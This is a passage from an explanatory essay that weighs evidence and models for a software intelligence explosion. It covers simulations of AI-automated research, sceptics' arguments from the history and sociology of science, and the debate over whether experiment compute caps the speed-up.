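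They then simulated what happens if computing power stays constant after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down depending on the return to research, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. The return falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

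| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software and half to compute, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took about three years.

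The one-year figures depend mostly on the jump in speed at the start. If software progress stayed at a constant pace after the jump, it would have to be 6 times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one year, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten years. The assumed range of starting speeds gives about a 60% chance of fitting in three years and a 17% chance of fitting in ten, almost the same as in the full simulation. Someone who accepted the jump but doubted that progress would keep accelerating could therefore agree with Forethought about the first year.

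Acceleration matters much more for short bursts. At a constant pace, the chance of making three years of progress in four months would be about 20% instead of 40%, and making ten years of progress in that time would be impossible.

The size of the jump is uncertain. In a survey, five researchers gave estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times for the speedup in overall progress. Most of Davidson and Houlden's methods gave a speedup of 10 to 28 times for software progress, but they chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

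How long an explosion could last depends on how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden assumed there is room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, partly by comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn. They estimated that training the AI systems that do the research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and that learning can be much better than the brain's. They call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty. At the median values, the return falls below 1 after software covers only about a sixth of that distance, and progress then starts to slow.

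This makes their forecast less dramatic than *AI 2027*'s. They estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than its median scenario.

### Narrow progress and growth spurts

The condition treats capability as a single number, but the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect those abilities to accelerate first, along with others whose results a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. AI might solve famous mathematical problems and find new materials while improving slowly at work where the standards of success are less clear.

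Broad abilities will accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep improving them enough. Suppose efficiency doubles in six months, then in four, then in three, and these doublings add 10, 5 and 2.5 points to the score on a test of broad ability. Progress on the test then slows from about 1.7 points a month to 1.25 and then 0.8, even though algorithmic efficiency is accelerating.

Some evidence suggests a gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But slow adoption could explain this finding just as well as narrow abilities could.

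Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader progress. While trying to raise benchmark scores, an AI system might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples or to keep learning after release. Such a method would help with many tasks that are hard to check. AI could also help build practice tasks for more subjects.

Acceleration may also stop because AI improves some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary processes, and each uses 50 units of compute. AI helps researchers improve only one of them:

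| Compute for the improved process | Compute for the other process | Total | Overall efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| Almost 0 | 50 | About 50 | About 2 |

The first doubling raises overall efficiency by a third, but each later one adds less. Even unlimited progress on one process can only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The product r × u × c may be above 1 for a while, then fall as the process without AI's help takes up most of the compute.

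A spurt also ends when a method gets close to its best possible performance. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, improving the program can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Testing whether a model runs faster, for example, is much easier than establishing that a new network design is better. Large gains on code optimisation, such as those on Anthropic's speed test, are therefore weak evidence that the whole loop can keep accelerating. It is more useful to ask whether AI is also speeding up the parts that would otherwise become the bottleneck.

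### How long each round takes

Economic models usually treat AI improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps researchers find the next one. In practice, a company has to develop a method, build it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and his August 2026 paper shows that it determines whether capability could, even in theory, become infinite by a fixed date.

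Suppose each generation takes three months and triples algorithmic efficiency. Four generations fit into a year, so efficiency rises 81-fold. If each generation multiplies efficiency by more than the last did, growth will be faster than exponential. But there are only four improvements a year, so efficiency at the end of any year is finite.

Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if an unlimited number of generations fit in before that date. They would fit if the first generation took a month and each later one took half as long as the one before, because the total would never exceed two months. But if generations shortened more slowly, taking a month, then a half, a third and a quarter of a month, and so on, the total would grow without limit. Capability would then still be finite at every date, however large the improvement in each generation.

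Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI replaced the slow human steps, then settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally level off.

Forethought had argued that training time need not prevent an explosion. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. Ord accepts that AI could shorten the loop substantially but expects it to reach some minimum length. The two positions are compatible for the early part of an explosion but differ on how long it could continue.

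This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because they define self-sustaining acceleration as a rising growth rate, which doesn't require capability to become infinite. But a single measurement can't establish what will happen later. A product above 1 today may not stay above 1, and an explosion could still come later even if the product is now below 1. Ord treats such measurements as limited evidence and recommends also tracking how they change and how short each generation can become.

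Progress could be dangerously fast without exploding in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup stayed at that level, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Two conditions instead of one

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli challenges how these models count research labour. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

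Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two eventually determines the pace of progress. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the research as a whole, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

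Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, only just above the threshold of 1. The figure is the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold).

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. If AI can do all tasks up to a certain length, the share left to people depends on how much research time goes into longer ones. Across the task lengths METR measured, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

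Efficiency therefore looks like the likelier obstacle. In 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, the results were:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest did.

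The capability result is uncertain. The estimated return is 3.45, but its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2. The estimate of how much work lies in long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could hinder an explosion. On the other hand, it counts superhuman research taste only as a gain in efficiency, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

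Tadepalli's results are compatible with the 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues because the two calculations describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI add to research effort now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress is heading once AI can do nearly all the tasks. The feedback could be too weak to sustain itself today and become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

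Both calculations depend heavily on how fast efficiency is growing, and AI companies have much better data on this than outsiders do. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the training compute of recent models, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

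## The sceptics' view: how scientific knowledge is produced

A sceptic can accept the economists' equations and doubt only their inputs. Ramez Naam, a technologist who made early, accurate forecasts about solar power and batteries, takes this position in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects AI to improve very fast compared with nearly any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put r × u × c at 0.1 to 0.2 in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which he uses, well below their estimate of 0.6. A value that low would follow if algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year and AI had doubled researchers' productivity instead of quadrupling it.

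Naam also argues that AI companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithmic efficiency growing steadily. If AI doubled research effort once, that would provide only about seven and a half months of the required increase in effort.

Another of Naam's arguments now looks weaker. In late September he saw no signs of acceleration, but about six weeks later METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. His conclusion could still be right, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

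Other sceptics think the equations are wrong, whatever values are put into them. They draw on the history and sociology of science, and object to treating research as a process that turns a quantity of labour into a quantity of progress. Much of their evidence comes from laboratories, where experiments are slow and records are poor. AI research is mostly digital and often produces results within hours or days, so some of these objections apply to it much less than others.

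### Progress as one number

Forecasters usually track how fast algorithmic efficiency or a capability index rises. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science does not advance along a single line. Most of the time, scientists in a field share a framework, or paradigm, that determines which questions they ask and what they accept as an answer. They solve puzzles within it and set aside results that don't fit. Sometimes those results later cause a crisis, and a new framework replaces the old one.

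Replacing a framework is a different kind of achievement from working within it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Winch. A biochemist who discovers a new germ adds a fact to medicine, whereas the person who first introduced the idea of a germ changed how doctors diagnosed illness and what they asked about its causes. A count of discoveries would weight the two contributions equally.

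The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about astronomy in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions accurately. When a prediction failed, they added another small circle, called an epicycle, to the planet's path. The Sun-centred model was about equally accurate, and it won because it explained the same movements much more simply. Astronomers would never have reached it by improving predictions alone. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will improve the predictions of flawed theories in many sciences, as epicycles did in astronomy, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. They also doubt that anyone will find one true measure of scientific progress. If someone did, scientists would optimise for it and it would stop being a good measure.

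AI research is unusual in having measures that most researchers accept. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of the field, describes how benchmarks came to give AI researchers immediate, explicit feedback, and how this prepared the way for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning is probably the closest thing AI has had to a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Yet researchers could see it beat older methods on tests they already used, whereas astronomers could not choose between the two models of the planets by comparing their accuracy.

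Kuhn's argument is a weak objection to measuring AI progress with a number, because forecasters who want to know when AI will be able to do certain tasks don't need to measure everything scientists value. It is a much stronger objection to predictions that AI will soon produce "a century of progress" across all of science, since nobody knows how to measure that.

Kuhn's argument is stronger as an objection to extending the trend. Benchmarks reward a narrow kind of progress, and the field has narrowed too. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), a philosophical study of machine learning, describes how deep learning sidelined other methods around 2015, before researchers converged on the transformer. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, blames pressure from investors and competition among researchers. He told a conference that record amounts of money and talent had somehow narrowed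 the research, according to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI researchers may be particularly bad at finding new paradigms.

A trend measured within one framework shows how quickly researchers are improving that framework. To extend it across many more doublings, a forecaster has to assume either that the framework can still be improved a lot or that a replacement will arrive in time. Davidson and Houlden guess that 6 to 16 years' worth of software progress remains, and the width of that range shows how little anyone knows about the limit.

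Cheap AI labour could make it easier to find a replacement, because a company could afford to test ideas that ambitious human researchers would not risk their careers on. But copies of one model have all been trained on the same literature, so they may favour the ideas that are fashionable in it.

### Researchers as units of labour

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli rejects this assumption because researchers vary so much in talent. Sociologists of science have a different objection, which applies even to researchers of equal talent. Much of what scientists contribute is know-how they picked up through practice and from each other, and new recruits start without it.

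In the 1950s, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this the tacit part of knowledge. Even mathematics depends on it. In an example from Collins, a teacher can explain the rules for solving equations in a week, but the pupil must already know how to use a symbol. The pupil must know, for instance, that x means the same thing in chalk as in print but can stand for a different number in the next problem. Nobody learns this from a list of rules, and anyone who tried to write a complete list would soon be listing every way people have ever used x.

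Collins then looked at how this kind of knowledge spreads. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. The equipment was inexpensive, at between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The Canadians had published papers, spoken at conferences and received visitors from all over the world.

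Even so, Collins met nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts failed because the person giving the advice had all the details but had never built the laser. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

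The builders could not have written complete instructions, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how they worked. A Canadian scientist realised, only because of earlier experience, that another group's success depended on a property of an electrical component that everyone had thought unimportant. The designers of one version supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly into shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

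Some of the obstacles came from ordinary secrecy. Scientists answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer anything more. A Canadian told Collins that a published article always proves that its authors have done something, but never contains enough for anyone else to do it. AI researchers inside a company would face this obstacle with rivals' methods but not with the company's own.

The physicists Iulia Georgescu and Venkatesh Narayanamurti apply the idea of tacit knowledge to AI in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, a 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute. They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. Journals and books are the tip, and even there, just under half of the publications in one large database are open to all or come from publishers with known deals with AI companies. Below the surface are laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports, which are hard to find.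 Deeper still is what people know but never recorded, including most of what they learned from failures. A model trained on published science therefore learns what worked, but much less about why or what else people tried. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest testing how much this matters by training one model only on successes and another on failures as well.

AI research leaves a much fuller record than laser-building did. A training run is a computer program, and someone with the code, the data and the settings can usually run it again. CORE-Bench, on which AI has a near-perfect score, is an easier test than the one the British laboratories faced, because it supplies the code and they had only a description of the laser. But a new researcher inside an AI company would also start with the code. Failed experiments leave code and logs too, which a company can use to train its models.

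AI can also acquire know-how that nobody has written down. Georgescu and Narayanamurti treat mathematics, where AI has solved well-known problems, as an apparent exception, and attribute it to how thoroughly mathematicians document their work. A reader who replied on the Cosmos Institute site offers a better explanation, which also covers coding. In both fields, AI can test its attempts and use the results, for example by running code and revising it when a test fails. Reinforcement learning works this way, and it can build a skill even if nobody could state the rule. In biology or materials science, an AI system without a laboratory has only other people's tidied accounts of experiments to learn from. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think robots will eventually have to practise at the bench, as PhD students do.

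Another reader points out that the essay confuses tacit knowledge with the need for trial and error. Tacit knowledge is what somebody already knows but has not written down, while trial and error is how people discover what nobody knows yet. If no one has ever tested which of fifty settings trains a model best, nobody has tacit knowledge of the answer to pass on, and the team has to run the tests. An AI researcher that lacks tacit knowledge needs contact with experts or a chance to practise, but one that has to discover something new needs experiments, which in AI research require computing power.

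Collins's own evidence shows that experiments can sometimes replace contact. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything about it. He said the TEA laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the work was done by hand.

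His later work raises a harder problem. According to Taber's (2013) review of one of his books, Collins came to think that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society instead of an individual, and that people acquire it by taking part in that society. On this view, a machine could practise for ever and still not know how to act when the right action depends on the social setting. In AI research, the relevant society is a few thousand people at a handful of companies. Much of their conversation takes place in messages, shared documents and comments on code, all of which AI can read, so the problem is smaller than in a laboratory where people pass on advice in person.

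Two parts of the objection still apply to AI research. The first is that the largest training runs cost too much to repeat for practice. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods behave very differently at larger scales, so lessons from practice on small models may be wrong for large ones. The few people who have managed several of the largest runs may know things that AI has had little chance to learn.

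The other concerns what an agent learns during a project. Until the company trains a model on that experience, the agent can pass it on only through notes and other records, and written accounts were not enough for the laser builders. But once training has built a skill into a model, every copy has it, so know-how can spread more easily than in any human laboratory. The assumption that researchers are interchangeable is badly wrong for people but may be closer to the truth for AI.

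### Research taste as one skill

The AI Futures Model places all researchers on one scale of taste, but what people call taste seems to include several abilities. Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote the economist W. Brian Arthur, who used "deep craft" to mean knowing what is likely to work, which methods and settings to choose, what to ignore and whom to ask for help. Someone can be good at some of these and poor at others. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small test in which agents proposed directions that experts found impressive, then abandoned them because of results from poor data. The researchers who ran the test disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck in their first approach.

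Kuhn's work also suggests that if a shared framework determines which problems look promising, expert opinion is a poor guide to ideas that break with that framework. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead although other people had assured them, in writing and in person, that it could not work. A journal then rejected their first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. They would have scored badly on a test that measured taste by agreement with other experts.

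AI research offers a way around this, because many ideas can be tested within days. An evaluator can ask a model which of several experiments will succeed, then run them all and score the model on the results instead of on opinions. This works best for small improvements, since the value of the most important ideas may take the longest to appear. Anyone who judged the transformer by small runs, for example, would have underestimated it.

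A single number can still be a reasonable summary if the abilities improve together, or if strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Otherwise, the slowest ability limits the rest, as in ronbodkin's version of the model, where one slow skill delayed the last milestone by 20 months. This objection therefore applies fully to AI research. It is a reason to expect later dates and a wider range of them, but it does not show that AI will fail to acquire any particular part of taste.

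### From a result to usable knowledge

In the forecasting models, a better method counts as progress as soon as research produces it, or as soon as a company has trained an AI model with it. In most sciences, other researchers first have to notice a result, check it, understand it and build on it.

Each of these steps takes attention, which is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Johan Chu and James Evans, who argue that when a field publishes too many papers, scholars fall back on the famous ones and it becomes harder for new ideas to get noticed. If they are right, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up progress, because scholars' attention would still be the limit.

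Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that solving problems is useful largely because it leaves people with a better understanding. They retell a story from the mathematician William Thurston, who as a young man proved the main theorems in foliation theory. Other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the area because he was "cleaning it out". Many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and he had already proved the most prestigious results. Thurston later thought that few living mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had then. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once by solving the problems that give people a reason to learn those fields.

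Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, explain how scientists might fail to notice such a loss. They identify four roles that scientists imagine for AI: an Oracle that reads the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for data or human subjects, a Quant that analyses large datasets, and an Arbiter that reviews papers. In each role, AI seems able to overcome human limits, which inclines people to trust it. They may then believe they understand something better than they do. They may also think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Research could become a monoculture in which one set of methods and questions crowds out the others, and scientists would "produce more but understand less".

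Messeri and Crockett do not expect better AI to solve this, because more convincing systems would attract more misplaced trust. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it describes the AI of 2025, while the forecasts concern much more capable systems. Messeri and Crockett's argument answers that objection for claims about trust, but it works less well for claims about AI's errors, which better systems could reduce.

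Most of this applies much more to other sciences than to research inside an AI company. If a new training method produces a better model, the company can use it immediately, even if nobody can explain why it works and the rest of the field never reads about it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI papers have become so easy to produce that some researchers put their names to almost 100 a year, while the pace of progress seemed mostly flat in 2025. But companies do not need papers to improve their models, and they keep many of their best methods unpublished, so a glut of papers is weak evidence about how fast they are progressing.

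Checking results is a problem for AI companies too. Suppose that 1 in 20 new ideas improves a model, and that a small test passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 45 good ones and 95 useless ones pass. About two-thirds of the ideas that pass are useless, and the company needs larger experiments to find out which. If AI produces 10,000 ideas, the company has 1,400 to sort through instead of 140. Its rate of progress then depends on how efficiently it can tell the good ideas from the bad, and producing more ideas adds little.

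AI can help with the checking, but Messeri and Crockett's warning about monocultures applies here. If copies of one model propose the ideas, run the tests and review the results, they may all overlook the same mistake. People who no longer understand the methods would be less likely to catch it.

A company also has to turn better methods into effects on the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that this will take decades because people develop methods, build products and change their habits at very different speeds. In their newsletter's guide to the essay, they say self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design.

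Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that the economy will change as quickly as AI does. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI research will speed up, because an AI company's own researchers can use a new model before anyone else adopts it. Slow adoption could hold back research mainly by weakening the revenue loop.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about obstacles that nobody has noticed yet is harder to answer. They observe in their account of the agent test that few people recognised the importance of energy supplies for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. The value of good practice environments for training was similarly unclear until companies needed them. Forecasters build their models from the inputs that have limited progress so far, so a model can leave out whatever will limit progress next. Companies found ways to deal with both shortages,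 which is some reason for optimism, but the solutions took money and time as well as ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

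## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about shortages that nobody has noticed yet, but both sides already know about the shortage of chips for experiments. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a day, and its researchers already have more ideas than that. If the company adds a million AI researchers, they can propose millions of experiments a day, but the chips can still run only 100.

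Progress speeds up at first because the new researchers choose better experiments and waste less chip time. Once they are using the chips as well as possible, they have to wait for chips to become free before they can run more experiments. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress on the same chips slows down again. People who expect a software intelligence explosion accept that researchers would have to wait for chips, but they think very capable researchers could learn so much from each experiment that the wait would matter little until late in the explosion.

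### Two formulas for combining labour and compute

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, both set to 1 today, and let Y be the pace of software progress compared with today. In the Cobb–Douglas function,

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α).

If α is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, a hundred times the labour makes progress ten times as fast. Each extra researcher helps less than the one before, but there is no upper limit on how fast progress can get as labour grows.

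The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function can include such a limit:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable, and as ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas form. When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits output however much there is of the other.

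In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives an example with ρ at −0.2, α at 0.5 and compute fixed at 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. In this example, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast.

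| Research labour | Pace with Cobb–Douglas | Pace with ρ = −0.2 | Pace with ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Davidson was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had used a value of about −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing. He says economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap anywhere from about 2 to about 100.

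The choice of function also affects whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions for this at a company whose AI can fully replace its researchers. If ρ is above 0, the return to research only has to exceed 1. Under Cobb–Douglas, the return multiplied by labour's exponent has to exceed 1, so an exponent of 0.5 requires a return above 2. If ρ is below 0, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

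### How companies spend their research compute

The estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research cost and brings the total to about $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final run from details such as the number of chips and the length of training. These runs totaled about $500 million.

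Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest covers more than experiments, since companies also use research compute to generate training data and train models they never release.

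Heavy spending on experiments does not prove that they set a hard limit. Under Cobb–Douglas, a company that spends its money well gives each input a share of the budget equal to that input's exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of a third, a hundred times the labour would make progress 4.6 times as fast. But the salary share does not help to estimate ρ, because a single year's budget cannot show how easily a company could replace one input with the other.

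### The evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate whether computing power can replace researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If it can replace researchers, companies should have bought so much more of it that its share of their research budgets grew, whereas if the two are complements, that share should have fallen.

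They measured the response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute was based on what cloud companies charge to rent chips. The figures for research compute were the weakest part of the data, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They based this on a news report that gave roughly that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

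When compute is measured as raw computing power, the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is 2.58. At that value, labour could replace compute, so compute would not cap the speed-up. When compute is measured as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

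The two measures give opposite answers because raw computing power got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout the period. With the first measure, this suggests that they bought more compute because it was cheap, but with the second it suggests that they paid more for experiments because they could not do without them.

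There is some reason to prefer the second version, because accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate so much if raw computing power were the right measure. But the second version depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, even though it is one of the two inputs the study was meant to measure. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

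The one-third ratio may also be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort them.

The first version's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only the data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, with a standard error large enough that the true value could be below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1.

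Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is correct, and that four companies over a few years provide little data. A later paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues describes the findings as inconclusive. The unresolved question is whether researchers need larger experiments as the largest models grow.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries are a good guide to AI research. They usually come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. In that range the three columns of the table are almost identical, but forecasting an explosion requires extrapolating to a thousand or a hundred thousand times the labour. The estimates measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. Over longer periods economists find values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps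 because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research within days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust a cap of 6, but they do not show that the true cap is much higher. Davidson bases his case for a much higher cap on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of software more efficient. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible.

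Denain and Wu note that chips used for experiments often sit idle between runs or while researchers deal with failed jobs. If chips do useful work 30% of the time, removing all the idle time would only roughly triple the number of experiments. The rest of the gain would have to come from better ideas and better-designed tests. Davidson's estimate of how much these would add is a judgement, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a low cap.

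Another argument against a low cap is that companies' computing power has grown much faster than their research staff over the last decade. If the two were strong complements, staff would by now be the bottleneck and extra chips would be worth little, yet companies still compete to buy them. This is good evidence against a strongly negative ρ if the relevant input is raw computing power. It is much weaker evidence if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because each of those now uses more computing power too.

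Davidson also argues that the supply of experiments would grow. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both inputs, so the CES formula with fixed compute would no longer apply.

A sceptic can answer that the same method also improves the company's best model. If experiments are useful only when they use models close to that one, the company can't run any more of them than before. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

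Researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this one-off gain does not change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments, relative to the size of the largest models.

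Finally, Davidson points out that an explosion needs only one route that avoids the shortage of compute. AI might improve through better training data, or through software that helps existing models use tools and plan their work. But generating training data also takes a lot of compute. Running the AI researchers does too, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the researchers and their experiments.

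Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value within this range matters little until AI labour has grown enormously. The table suggests that it matters somewhat sooner. With a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times as fast with ρ at 0 (Cobb–Douglas) as with ρ at −0.2.

He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. If it normally grows tenfold a year, that would be five years of progress in one. Forethought later estimated a chance of about 60% for a less extreme event, three years of progress in one.

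### Methods that need large training runs

Small experiments are useful only if their results hold for large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the two most important advances they studied became much more valuable as training runs grew.

The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers had been making models too large for their data, a mistake that did little harm in small training runs but more in large ones.

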